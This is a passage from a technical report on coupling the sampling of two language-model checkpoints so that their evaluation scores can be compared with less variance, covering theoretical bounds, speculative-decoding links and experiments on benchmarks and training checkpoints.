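A sequence-level coupling treats each complete output as a single draw, so its highest possible agreement is the sum of min(A(y), B(y)) over complete outputs y. Each term multiplies the token probabilities under each model before taking the minimum, whereas the tokenwise sum takes the minimum at every token and then multiplies. Tokens that are more likely under B than under A can therefore make up for tokens that are less likely under B.

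Coupling complete outputs instead of individual tokens can greatly increase agreement. Suppose each output is a series of 1,000 coin tosses, with a 0.51 chance of heads under A and 0.50 under B. The TV per token is 0.01, so tokenwise agreement is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. For a complete output, the ratio of its probabilities under A and B depends only on the number of heads. That number averages 510 under A and 500 under B, with a standard deviation of about 16 under both. The overlap between these two distributions, which equals the sequence-level agreement, is about 0.75.

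If an output from A has exactly 510 heads and 490 tails, the tokenwise coupling copies each head to B with probability 0.50/0.51 and each tail with certainty, so it copies the whole output with probability 0.00004. But each tail is slightly more likely under B than under A, which nearly offsets the lower probability of the heads. The complete output is 0.82 times as likely under B as under A, so a sequence-level coupling copies it 82% of the time.

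For these coins, half the pairs of sequences differ after 69 tosses under the tokenwise coupling, compared with about 4,550 under the sequence-level one. In general, if the coins' probabilities of heads differ by a small amount e, these numbers of tosses are about 0.69/e and 0.45/e².

### Upper bounds on the loss

Let TV now stand for the total variation distance between the two models' distributions over complete outputs. This is the lowest probability of disagreement that any coupling can reach. Eckstein and Pammer first showed that under the tokenwise maximal coupling, n-token outputs differ with probability at most (2ⁿ − 1)·TV. Acciaio and colleagues reduced the factor to 2n − 1 and proved that no smaller factor works for every pair of distributions.

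A two-token version of their example comes close to the limit of 3:

| Output | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|
| Sure. | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Sure! | 0 | 0.01 |
| Sorry. | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Sorry! | 0.01 | 0 |

The TV between complete outputs is 0.01. A sequence-level coupling pairs "Sorry!" with "Sure!" and matches everything else, so the first words differ only when exclamation marks will follow. A tokenwise coupling draws the first words before the punctuation, and they match 99% of the time. After either matching word, one checkpoint adds an exclamation mark with probability 0.01/0.505, or about 2%, and the other never does. The outputs therefore differ with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%.

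Feng and colleagues give a short proof that the factor cannot exceed n if every token is independent of the earlier ones, as with the coins. Under any coupling, the probability that the outputs differ is at least the largest TV at any position. Under the tokenwise coupling, that probability is at most the sum of the TVs at all n positions, which is no more than n times the largest.

These factors are useful only when the checkpoints are extremely close. For 1,000-token outputs with a TV of 0.0001, the general bound caps tokenwise disagreement at 20%. At a TV of 0.001, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

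Bounds based on KL divergence show the cost of length in another way. Pinsker's inequality limits the disagreement of a sequence-level coupling to √(KL / 2), where KL is the divergence between complete outputs. Beiglböck and Zona prove that the tokenwise maximal coupling satisfies

Pr(outputs differ) ≤ √(n × KL / 2)

The extra √n comes from adding the square roots of per-token KL divergences. Tokenwise disagreement is at most the sum of the per-token distances, each weighted by the probability that the outputs are still identical. Pinsker's inequality bounds each distance by the square root of half the KL divergence at that position. The n divergences add up to the total, but their square roots can add up to as much as √n times the square root of the total, which happens when the divergence is spread evenly over the positions. Coins with a very small bias come arbitrarily close to the bound,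 so it cannot be improved in general.

The sequence-level bound guarantees at least 50% agreement if the total KL is at most 0.5, however long the outputs are. The tokenwise bound guarantees this only if the total KL is at most 0.5/n, or 0.0005 for 1,000 tokens. For the coins, the total KL is 0.2, so the sequence-level bound on disagreement is 0.32, not far above the true value of 0.25. The tokenwise bound is 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

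Beiglböck and Zona, like Acciaio and colleagues, define total variation without the factor of ½, so it runs from 0 to 2. The factor 2n − 1 is the same under either definition, but the KL bounds differ. Their bound of √n × √(2 KL) becomes √(n × KL / 2) in the units used here.

### Letting one side look ahead

A coupling between the two extremes relaxes the tokenwise condition in one direction only. B's next token must still have B's distribution given both texts so far, but A's tokens may depend on B's earlier tokens. In practice, A generates a complete draft first, and whether B keeps the draft's early tokens can depend on the later ones.

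All three couplings start from an output written by A and compute the probability that B keeps it. Let ρₖ be the ratio of B's probability for the kth token to A's. The couplings differ only in when they cap the product of these ratios at 1:

- Tokenwise: multiply min(1, ρₖ) over all positions, so every ratio has its own cap.
- One-sided: start with p₀ = 1 and set pₖ = min(1, pₖ₋₁ × ρₖ), so the cap applies to the running product.
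- Sequence-level: multiply all the ratios and cap the result once.

Suppose each output has two independent tokens. At each position, A gives token 1 a probability of 2/3 and token 2 a probability of 1/3, and B gives them 1/3 and 2/3.

| A's output | Probability under A | Ratios | Tokenwise | One-sided | Sequence-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4/9 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1, 2 | 2/9 | 1/2, 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
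| 2, 1 | 2/9 | 2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 1/9 | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average agreement | | | 4/9 | 5/9 | 6/9 |

Under the one-sided rule, a later token can make up for an earlier one, as in the output 1, 2, but not the reverse, so the output 2, 1 gains nothing from its first token.

*Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule to judge a draft as a whole rather than token by token. Its acceptance probabilities follow the same recursion that Beiglböck and Zona derive for one-sided couplings, with A as the draft model and B as the large one. The probability of keeping at least the first k tokens of the draft is pₖ. In the two-token example, the ordinary token-by-token test keeps an average of 1.11 tokens per draft, while block verification keeps 1.22.

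The benefit grows with length. Beiglböck and Zona prove that the best one-sided coupling disagrees with probability at most √(2 × KL), whichever checkpoint has the extra freedom. This is twice Pinsker's bound for complete outputs, and the number of tokens does not appear in it. For the coins, a normal approximation gives these agreement probabilities:

| Tosses | Tokenwise | One-sided | Sequence-level |
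|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

An evaluator can therefore get most of the gain from linking whole outputs without a full sequence-level coupling. Given stored outputs from A, the evaluator could score each one under B, use block verification to choose how much of the beginning to keep, and generate the rest with B. This procedure doesn't require searching for a suitable output, but it needs both checkpoints' probabilities, so the checkpoints can't be run separately as they can with shared noise.

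### The sequence-level coupling

The program reaches the highest possible agreement by applying the accept-or-redraw version of maximal coupling to complete outputs. It generates y from A, scores it under B and uses it as the output of both checkpoints with probability min(1, B(y) / A(y)). Otherwise it keeps y for A and draws candidates z from B, accepting each with probability max(0, 1 − A(z) / B(z)), until it accepts one.

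The search averages one candidate per run, so the method generates one output from each checkpoint on average, as independent sampling does. It also scores an average of two finished texts, one under each checkpoint, which is usually much faster than generating them. But a few runs need a very long search, so an evaluation that has to finish every prompt can take far longer than the average suggests.

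The method can fail for several reasons, the most basic being a lack of overlap between the two models' outputs. The coins would match only 0.2% of the time after 100,000 tosses, and a fine-tuning run that changes the style of every answer could lower agreement as much within a few sentences. To check for this in advance, we can use a formula from *On Computing Total Variation Distance Between Mixtures of Product Distributions* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) that expresses TV as the average of max(0, 1 − B(y)/A(y)) over outputs y from A. With 1,000 scored outputs, the standard error is at most 0.016, which is small enough to tell whether agreement is closer to 5% or 50% but not to measure a TV of 0.0001.

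A second weakness is that this method tries to match only whole outputs. If the program rejects A's output, B's replacement may differ from the first word onward, whereas a tokenwise coupling would often have kept the two texts identical at the start. When the opening words largely determine the score, as they can for refusals, a shared opening may be more useful than a higher chance of a complete match.

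Samplers that discard unlikely tokens can reduce agreement further. If A's output y contains even one token that B's sampler excludes, B(y) is 0, whatever tokens follow. If this happened independently with probability 1 in 500 at each position, only about 14% of 1,000-token outputs would avoid it, and no coupling could raise agreement above 14%.

Numerical error is more dangerous because it can bias the comparison as well as weaken the coupling. Both acceptance tests require the probabilities the program actually sampled from. If the scoring software's log-probabilities differ from the generating software's by 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, the ratio for a 1,000-token output is wrong by a factor of 2.7. B's outputs would then no longer follow B's distribution.

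### Shared beginnings between training checkpoints

How long do real checkpoints stay together? Some of the best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a model repeatedly answers the same problems while training changes it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEC-RL*, save time by reusing the answers from the previous pass through the problems. With A as the old checkpoint and B as the current one, their program goes through an old answer and keeps each token with probability

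min(1, ℓ × B(token) / A(token))

At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the text, and B generates a new ending. If the leniency ℓ is 1, the length of the text kept has the same distribution as the length of the shared beginning under a tokenwise maximal coupling.

Liu and colleagues report that the reusable beginnings of answers averaged hundreds of tokens, with averages reaching about 1,200, when answers were limited to 4,096 tokens. After the early part of training, the program reused roughly 60% to 85% of old answers in full. But these results come from values of ℓ between 1.16 and 1.65, depending on the training algorithm, so the beginnings are longer than an exact coupling would produce. At 1.65, the program always keeps a token if its probability has fallen by no more than 39%. Applied to the coins, this rule would copy all of A's outputs, so B would appear identical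 to A.

The strict rule saved much less. In a test on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, training without reuse generated 554.8 million tokens. Reuse lowered this to 182.7 million with ℓ = 1.65, but only to 419.1 million with the strict rule, ℓ = 1. The run had 90 steps of 8,192 answers each, so an answer averaged about 750 tokens, and the first six steps had no old answers to reuse. If answers were about equally long with and without reuse, the strict rule kept about 200 tokens per answer on average. A constant TV of roughly 0.5% per token would give the same average. The old and new checkpoints were only six training steps apart, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

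Liu and colleagues also found that the reusable beginnings were shortest around steps 10 to 20, when the model was changing quickly, and grew longer as the changes slowed.

Kim and colleagues tested SPEC-RL on three other models and found less reuse. Even with ℓ = 1.65, SPEC-RL reused only 4.4% to 50.2% of the answer tokens. They trained on 128 problems per step from a set of about 8,000, so an old answer came from a checkpoint about 60 steps back rather than six. The older checkpoints may explain part of the drop in reuse, although the models and problems also differed.

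They also point out that SPEC-RL is not exact even with ℓ = 1. After a rejection, the program draws the next token from B itself instead of from B's excess over A. The correct draw needs A's full distribution at that position, and storing a distribution for every token of every old answer would take too much memory. A developer comparing two saved checkpoints can avoid this problem by rerunning A to get its distribution at the one position where the rejection occurred. But fine-tuning often separates the checkpoints by hundreds or thousands of steps at a higher learning rate, so the shared beginnings would probably be shorter than 200 tokens.

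## What happens after the first difference

Once two linked outputs differ in one token, the checkpoints no longer condition on the same text. Suppose checkpoint A begins with "Sorry" and checkpoint B with "Sure". Even a single model would have very different next-token distributions after those two words. The total variation distance (TV) at the next position can therefore be close to 1, and it depends mostly on how the texts differ, not on how the checkpoints differ.

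Other differences matter much less. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that a model often spreads its probability over several tokens when the choice is only between equivalent wordings, such as "company" and "company's". Two texts that differ only in this way have similar likely continuations, so a good coupling could make many of the later tokens match.

### Noise that falls out of step

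Even a harmless difference can stop matching words from sharing noise if it changes the number of tokens. Suppose A writes "I can't help with that" and B writes "I really can't help with that", with one token per word. A picks "can't" at position 2 and B picks it at position 3. If the models share a separate draw of Gumbel noise at each position, these two picks use independent noise, and so does every later pair of matching words.

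De Mijolla and colleagues avoid this by carrying noise over from one position to the next. In the waiting-time form of Gumbel-max sampling, checkpoint A picks the token with the smallest Eᵢ / A(i). Let M be that smallest value. After each pick, their method does the following:

- For the chosen token, it draws a new exponential number.
- For every other token i, it replaces Eᵢ with Eᵢ − A(i) × M.

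Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so if a wait has not ended by time M, the remaining wait has the same distribution as a new one. The reduced numbers are therefore distributed like new ones, and each output still follows its model's distribution. But a token with a low probability at one position keeps almost the same noise at the next. If "help" has favourable noise, it keeps this advantage until the model picks it, at whatever position that happens. Both outputs also use the same stored list of new numbers for each token.

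To test this, they asked four models 300 questions in two wordings each and measured how similar the two answers were in meaning, on a scale where 100 is identical:

| Model | Independent noise | Noise shared by position | Noise carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 71.2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.0 | 78.6 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 86.3 | 88.3 | 88.6 |

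Carrying the noise over helped the two base models much more than the two chat models. The test compared two prompts under one model, so the gain could differ for two checkpoints on one prompt.

### Chains that can meet again

Unlike two texts, two coupled Markov chains with short memories can become identical again after they differ. A chain's next state depends only on its current state, so two copies that reach the same state have the same distribution over future states.

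*Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings* relies on this property. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples from a complicated distribution by changing a state at random over many steps. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, each step proposes a new state and then accepts it or keeps the current one. To link two chains, the program draws their proposals from a maximal coupling and uses the same uniform random number for both acceptance decisions. The chains meet when the proposals are identical and both chains accept. From then on, their proposals match and they accept or reject together, so they never separate.

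Those two chains follow the same rule. Chains that follow slightly different rules would sometimes separate again after meeting. If chains that are together split with probability e at each step, and chains that are apart meet with probability r, they spend a fraction r / (r + e) of the time together in the long run. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this is 91%. For complete texts, r is 0 because two texts that have differed can't become identical again, so the fraction falls to 0.

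### How links decay in other simulations

Simulations of chemical reactions in cells show how much re-meeting can matter. To find out how sensitive a result is to a reaction rate, researchers run the simulation at two slightly different rates and compare. Anderson (2011), in *An Efficient Finite Difference Method for Parameter Sensitivities*, compares three ways to link the runs:

- Common random numbers: both runs use the same stream of random numbers.
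- Common reaction path: each type of reaction has its own stream, which both runs use.
- Coupled finite difference: each reaction occurs in both runs at once at the lower of their two current rates, and in only one run at a rate equal to the excess.

Coupled finite difference is a continuous-time counterpart of maximal coupling. In one test, molecules appeared at a rate of about 2 and each decayed at a rate of 0.1. The two runs' rates of appearance differed by 0.01. The variance of the difference in molecule counts eventually reached 40 under both methods that share streams, the same as for independent runs, but levelled off at 0.1 under coupled finite difference. Two runs with the same number of molecules have nearly the same future rates, so coupled finite difference couples them tightly again whenever their counts match. With shared streams, the counts may match while the runs are at different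 positions in the streams, just as an inserted word shifts the positions of later words in one output relative to the other.

In a model of a gene producing protein, Anderson needed 246,000 pairs of independent runs to reach the same precision as 25,980 pairs under common reaction path or 4,580 under coupled finite difference. In a simulation of a genetic switch, common reaction path did better early on, before the runs had drifted apart.

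Anderson also warns against carelessly tightening the link between two runs. Using the same noise for both runs' excess reactions, for example, changes the distribution of each run. For a single decaying molecule, the estimated sensitivity then approaches 0 as the gap between the rates shrinks, although the true value is about −0.37. Any scheme for realigning two language models' noise needs a proof, like the memoryless argument above, that each model still samples correctly.

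Some simulations can avoid misalignment by labelling random numbers by purpose. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) simulate disease in a population and assign a random number to each combination of person, decision and time step. An extra birth in one run then doesn't shift everyone else's numbers. They compared continuing an HIV-prevention programme for five years with stopping it. Relative to just using the same seed, their method reduced the number of runs needed to estimate infections averted by a factor of 24 at 5 years, 2.3 at 20 years and 1.4 at 50 years. The benefit faded because the programme eventually affected most people in the simulation. Words in a text don't have fixed identities as people do, so carrying noise over by token is only a rough substitute.

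Particle filters involve discrete choices that resemble choices of tokens. A particle filter tracks a hidden quantity, such as an animal population, using many simulated guesses called particles. It regularly discards particles that fit the observations poorly and copies those that fit well. Even with shared random numbers, a tiny change in the probabilities can make two filters copy unrelated particles. Jacob, Lindsten and Schön (2016), in *Coupling of Particle Filters*, tested better links on filters that ran for 1,000 time steps with slightly different parameters. They report how many times smaller the variance of the estimated difference was than with independent filters:

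| Gap between parameters | Sorted particles, shared random numbers | Maximal coupling | Transport coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 9.6 | 527.5 | 321.7 |
| 0.05 | 8.3 | 25.2 | 33.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 11.1 | 12.7 |

These links survive 1,000 steps partly because the test model keeps pulling the hidden quantity back towards zero, which brings separated particles closer together if they share the same noise. Sen, Thiery and Jasra (2016), in *On Coupling Particle Filter Trajectories*, studied models without this property and saw little gain from maximal coupling. The number of pairs with identical histories fell exponentially, and once a pair had separated, its particles were too far apart for shared noise to help. A transport coupling that paired nearby particles lost identical pairs slightly faster but was up to 1,000 times as efficient, counting both variance and computing time.

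Language models seem to fall somewhere in between. Chatzi and colleagues had a model continue an altered version of its own text and found that shared noise can preserve some similarity in wording after a difference. How much this helps a comparison depends on the scores.

### The covariance that remains

Suppose the checkpoints continue independently after the first difference. Extend the earlier notation so that h_A(s) is the average final score of checkpoint A's outputs that begin with the text s. Let S_A be A's text up to and including its first differing token, and S_B the same for B. If the outputs never differ, S_A and S_B are both the complete output. The law of total covariance gives

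c(x) = Cov( h_A(S_A), h_B(S_B) ) + E[ Cov( a, b | S_A, S_B ) ]

The last term is 0, because identical outputs have no randomness left and the others continue independently. Therefore

c(x) = Cov( h_A(S_A), h_B(S_B) )

Coupling helps to the extent that the two models' expected scores are positively correlated when their outputs first differ. If the shared text has nearly determined the score by then, the final scores will usually match even if the rest of the text is completely different. The covariance between the scores is close to 0 if the shared text is a poor predictor of the score, and it can be negative if the differing tokens push the expected scores in opposite directions.

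A simple model shows the effect of timing. Suppose the text gives no clue to a yes-or-no score until token m, which settles it completely. Suppose also that both checkpoints show the behaviour equally often, whether or not their outputs have already split. Pairs that are still identical after m tokens then have equal scores, and the rest have independent ones. The correlation between the scores is therefore the probability that the outputs are still identical after m tokens. With a TV of 0.01 per token:

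| Token that settles the score | Pairs still identical | Sampling variance, relative to independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 95% | 5% |
| 20th | 82% | 18% |
| 100th | 37% | 63% |
| 1,000th | 0.004% | practically 100% |

The total length of the output does not affect how much coupling helps. For example, coupling helps as much with a 1,000-token refusal that is certain after five tokens as with a five-token refusal.

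This may also explain why Sharma's economic simulations stayed strongly correlated over long training runs. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few stable tax regimes training reaches, and that adding a basic income only adjusts the policy within that regime. Under the same seed, average GDP with and without the basic income typically differed by less than 15% of the variation between seeds.

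### When the text settles the score

The first few tokens of an output often determine whether it is a refusal. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes the first few tokens of a refusal as a signal that shapes the rest of the response. It cites Qi and colleagues' finding that the KL divergence between models with and without safety training is heavily concentrated in those tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation. Once a refusal has begun, even the model before safety training tends to continue it, so training has little to correct in later tokens and mainly changes the first few.

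This pattern is less helpful for comparing a model before and after safety training, because the two checkpoints differ most at the tokens that determine the score. Part of the resulting disagreement comes from the real change in refusal rates, which no coupling can remove. Two safety-trained checkpoints are more likely to begin their responses with the same words.

Models that reason about safety before they answer may behave differently. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to do this and reports that the KL from the base model stays high throughout the output on safety prompts but low on general prompts. On safety prompts, linked outputs from the trained and base models would probably keep splitting during the reasoning, possibly before it is settled whether the model will refuse.

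Answers to reasoning problems usually take longer to settle. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) find that a model typically moves from tentative answers to a stable, confident one well before the reasoning ends, often in a single step. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. Even with the full 55% reduction, an answer that originally took 2,000 tokens of reasoning would still need 900. At a TV of 0.01 per token, about 0.01% of linked pairs would still be identical by then, compared with 41% at a TV of 0.001.

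Many answers settle later than that. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions about images that the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered incorrectly. In 33.8% of cases, the wrong option it finally chose was already the most probable by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed so at every later check. In the other two-thirds, the final choice became the most probable and stayed so only after the midpoint.

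These studies track the answer through finished texts. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model can give the correct answer when interrupted from whether that answer stays correct at every later check. Neither measures h_A directly, because another continuation from the same point might have ended differently. To estimate h_A, an evaluator has to generate many continuations from that point.

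In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 on 30 problems from each of seven tasks. At every position in a response, they tried each token with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from it. On one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token. The response then named Mia Sara instead, and from there almost every continuation gave the wrong answer.

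Tests on GPT-3.5 showed at least one abrupt change in the likely outcome on 63% of problems that involved joining the last letters of names, 43% of general-knowledge questions, 27% of grade-school mathematics problems and none of the coin-flip puzzles. Changes were most common early in the letter problems and in the middle of the mathematics problems, and many came near the end of the general-knowledge answers. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, so the variation between tasks is more informative than the exact rates.

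### Branching from the split

An evaluator can also make a comparison more precise by generating several continuations. The evaluator runs the linked checkpoints until their outputs differ, generates m independent continuations from S_A with checkpoint A and m from S_B with checkpoint B, then subtracts B's average score from A's. If the outputs never differ, the score difference is 0 and no continuations are needed.

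This leaves the estimate unbiased, because each average has the correct expected value. Let v_A(S_A) be the variance of A's final score given that its output begins with S_A, and define v_B(S_B) in the same way. On one prompt, the variance is

Var( h_A(S_A) − h_B(S_B) ) + (1/m) E[ v_A(S_A) + v_B(S_B) ]

Branching reduces only the second term, while a new linked run reduces both, so branching is worthwhile mainly when the split comes late. If 1,000-token outputs split at token 900, generating another pair of continuations takes about a tenth as much computation as generating a new pair of outputs. If they split at token 20, it takes nearly as much. Choosing m after seeing where the split occurred does not introduce bias.

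### Where the difference comes from

Branching can also show which parts of the text produce the difference between two checkpoints. Let Hₖ be the average score on one prompt when checkpoint A writes the first k tokens and checkpoint B writes the rest. Then H₀ is B's average score and Hₙ is A's, where n is the maximum length. The true difference on the prompt is the sum of the steps between them:

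d(x) = (H₁ − H₀) + (H₂ − H₁) + … + (Hₙ − Hₙ₋₁)

In step k, A writes the first k − 1 tokens and B writes everything after token k. Only the checkpoint that picks token k changes. Therefore

d(x) = Σₖ E Σᵢ ( A(i | s) − B(i | s) ) × h_B(s, i)

Here E is the average over texts s of k − 1 tokens written by A, and h_B(s, i) is B's expected final score after s followed by token i. Each position contributes the gap between the checkpoints' probabilities multiplied by this expected final score.

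Suppose A begins with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" otherwise, while B begins with each half the time. After "Sorry", A refuses with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8. After "Sure", both refuse with probability 0.1. The refusal rates are then 58% for A and 45% for B, a difference of 13 points. If A writes the first word and B writes the rest, the refusal rate is 52%, so the first word contributes 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.1), or 7 points, and the rest of the text contributes 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.8), or 6 points. If B writes the first word and A writes the rest, the contributions are 8 and 5 points, so the split between positions depends partly on which model writes which part.

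At each position, the differences between the two models' token probabilities add up to 0, so a position contributes to the difference in expected score only if its tokens lead to different expected scores. Moving probability from "Sorry" to "Unfortunately" may change the text on many runs but contribute almost nothing to the difference in refusal rates.

The identity also leads to an estimator in which every run contains a split:

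1. Generate a text with A, compute the TV between the checkpoints at every position, and add these up to get T.
2. Choose a position with probability proportional to its TV.
3. At that position, draw one token from A's excess over B and another from B's excess over A.
4. Let B continue from each token, subtract the second final score from the first, and multiply the result by T.

If T is 0.1 and each continuation independently scores 1 half the time, the variance is 0.005. Ordinary linked runs would have a variance of about 0.05, because roughly a tenth of them split, and independent runs would have 0.5. Each run takes more compute than an ordinary linked run because it always generates two continuations. With 1,000 tokens at a TV of 0.01 each, T is 10 and the variance rises to 50, a hundred times that of independent runs. This estimator is therefore suitable only for checkpoints so close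 that most linked outputs would be identical.

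## Experiments on coupled generation with language models

Corvelo Benz and colleagues carried out the main benchmark test of shared noise between different language models and published it at the AISTATS conference in May 2026. They compared models within three families, each of which included quantised copies, meaning versions of a model with less precise weights:

| Family | Models | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
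| Llama | 1B, 3B, 8B and three quantised copies of the 8B model | 15 |
| Qwen | 7B and three quantised copies, two 3B models, 1.5B and the newer Qwen3-8B | 28 |
| Mistral | Three versions of the 7B model and two quantised copies of the latest | 10 |

All models sampled with Gumbel noise at a temperature of 0.7. For every question, each pair of models ran ten times with shared noise and a different seed each time.

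### Two conditions that guarantee lower variance

Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that shared noise reduces the variance of a score difference in two situations.

In one case, both models choose between the same two single-token answers, each model gives both answers positive probability, and the sampling rule is counterfactually stable. The models are then both correct as often as their separate success rates allow, which is the best case described earlier for yes-or-no scores.

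In the other, each question has exactly one correct token, both models give every token a positive probability, and the sampler uses Gumbel noise. The variance then falls if no token's probability differs between the models by more than some threshold. The proof starts from two identical models that each answer correctly with probability p. Both are correct with probability p under shared noise but only p² under independent noise. These probabilities change continuously with the models' token probabilities, so shared noise keeps its advantage when the models differ by a small enough amount. The proof doesn't give a value for the threshold, though the earlier argument from Harris's inequality needs none.

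An evaluator doesn't need to sample in either situation the theorems cover, because one pass through each network gives the exact probability of a correct answer. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point this out for the case of two possible answers. The theorems help explain why coupling works, but they don't cover the cases where it would be useful.

### How the study measured savings

The most detailed results are for the college computer science questions in MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Ten runs per question gave 1,000 samples. Corvelo Benz and colleagues treated the average score difference over all 1,000 as the true value. They then drew smaller subsets, 1,000 times at each size, and measured the average error of the resulting estimates. The saving is how many fewer samples are needed to reach the same error.

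The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so needing 40% fewer samples means that coupling removed about 40% of the variance of the difference between the two models on a single run. The subsets vary in their questions as well as their runs, so this variance includes variation between questions, which no coupling can remove.

### Savings for similar and dissimilar models

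On the computer science questions, comparing Llama 1B and 3B with shared noise took 40% fewer samples than with independent sampling to reach an average error of about 3.4 percentage points. For the most similar Llama models, the reduction was as high as 75%. The study's abstract attributes the 75% figure to "multiple benchmark datasets", but the detailed results behind it are for MMLU.

When two models were very different, their scores were essentially uncorrelated and coupling saved nothing. This can happen because the shared noise leads the models to unrelated answers, or because each model nearly always repeats its own answer to a question, which leaves little sampling noise for coupling to remove. The reported savings don't distinguish between these explanations.

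For the Qwen family, the study reports how many pairs saved at least 10% of samples:

| Benchmark | Required answer | Share of pairs | Number out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, college computer science | One letter | about 40% | 11 |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | One number | about 61% | 17 |
| HumanEval, programming | A Python function | about 32% | 9 |

A 10% saving is modest, since it narrows the standard error by only about 5%, and most Qwen pairs did not reach it on MMLU or HumanEval. But the benefit extended beyond quantised copies. The 7B model and its three quantised copies form only six pairs, so at least five other pairs passed the 10% threshold on MMLU, eleven on GSM8K and three on HumanEval.

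The Llama results on GSM8K and HumanEval follow the same pattern. Coupling reduced the number of samples needed to compare the 8B model with its 8-bit copy, whose scores were positively correlated. It made little difference for less similar pairs, whose scores had zero or negative correlations. Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe the Mistral results as qualitatively similar but give no percentages.

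### What the benchmarks show about length

These experiments provide little evidence about long outputs. The models were prompted to answer MMLU questions with a single letter and GSM8K problems with a single number, without the working that models usually write out for them. Only HumanEval required longer text, a complete function that had to pass a set of tests.

HumanEval also had the smallest share of Qwen pairs with a worthwhile saving, as expected if coupling weakens as answers get longer. But length can't be the only factor, because more pairs benefited on GSM8K, where answers are numbers, than on MMLU, where they are single letters and often shorter. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in how much sampling noise they produce.

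Code is also easier to couple than most other long text, because syntax determines many of its tokens. Two models have many more chances to differ in a free-form answer sampled at temperature 1.

### Longer answers from training checkpoints

Zhang and colleagues tested this harder case in November 2026. They used open-ended prompts, a temperature of 1 and answers of up to 768 tokens, which a language-model judge scored from 1 to 10. They compared independent generation with two couplings, shared Gumbel noise and a maximal coupling of complete outputs.

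One experiment compared two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B, each with three updated versions of itself. Each update was trained for only eight steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. The experiment ran each of 32 prompts 64 times. The standard errors below are in points on the judge's scale and include only sampling noise. The repeat rates were calculated from the study's counts of distinct answers.

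| Model and measure | Independent | Shared Gumbel noise | Whole-output coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard error | 0.0308 | 0.0185 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen, updated versions' answers that repeat another answer exactly | 1% | 45% | 89% |
| SmolLM2, standard error | 0.0303 | 0.0107 | 0.0044 |
| SmolLM2, updated versions' answers that repeat another answer exactly | 0% | 83% | 98% |

Shared noise divided the variance by 2.8 for Qwen and 8 for SmolLM2, so a large reduction is possible even with long answers when the checkpoints are extremely close. Whole-output coupling divided it by about 10 for Qwen and 47 for SmolLM2. Shared noise reduced the variance less because it links the outputs one token at a time.

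Removing the randomness would not have made the Qwen answers match much more often. At temperature 0, the original model and its three updates gave 80 distinct answers out of 128, so only half of the updated models' answers repeated another one. The updates changed the weights only slightly, but this was often enough to alter a long answer.

When linked runs almost always match, the estimated standard error can be too small. If all 64 linked runs on a prompt match, the observed variance is 0, but Zhang and colleagues calculate, using a conservative 95% confidence limit, that the true difference on that prompt could still be as large as 0.5 points. Lowering this limit to 0.05 points would take 663 matching runs.

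### Results after more training

In a second experiment, closer to ordinary model development, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by reinforcement learning for 250 steps, three separate times, and compared the original model with the checkpoints at steps 10, 50 and 250. With 128 prompts and 16 runs per prompt, the combined standard error of the three differences was 0.83 to 0.88 times as large with shared noise as with independent generation. Shared noise therefore reduced the variance by 23% to 32%, compared with 40% to 49% for whole-output coupling.

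Judging from the counts of distinct answers, only about 3% to 9% of the trained checkpoints' answers under shared noise were exact repeats. If the other pairs' scores had been independent, the variance would have fallen by roughly the same percentage. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from pairs of answers that differed but still received correlated scores, perhaps because they had a common opening or similar wording. This is the best evidence so far that shared noise remains useful after two answers first differ.

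According to the study's cost records, whole-output coupling used 41% to 49% more generation time. On generation costs alone, shared noise gave the better return in all six comparisons (three training runs with two repetitions each). Including the judge's fees reverses the ranking, because scoring cost more than generating and whole-output coupling left fewer answers to score.

The averages over three checkpoints conceal how quickly the outputs moved apart. Under whole-output coupling, the counts imply these rates of agreement with the original model:

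| Training step | Identical answers | Improvement in average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 0.02 to 0.04 points |
| 50 | 32% | 0.15 to 0.20 points |
| 250 | 12% | 0.32 to 0.35 points |

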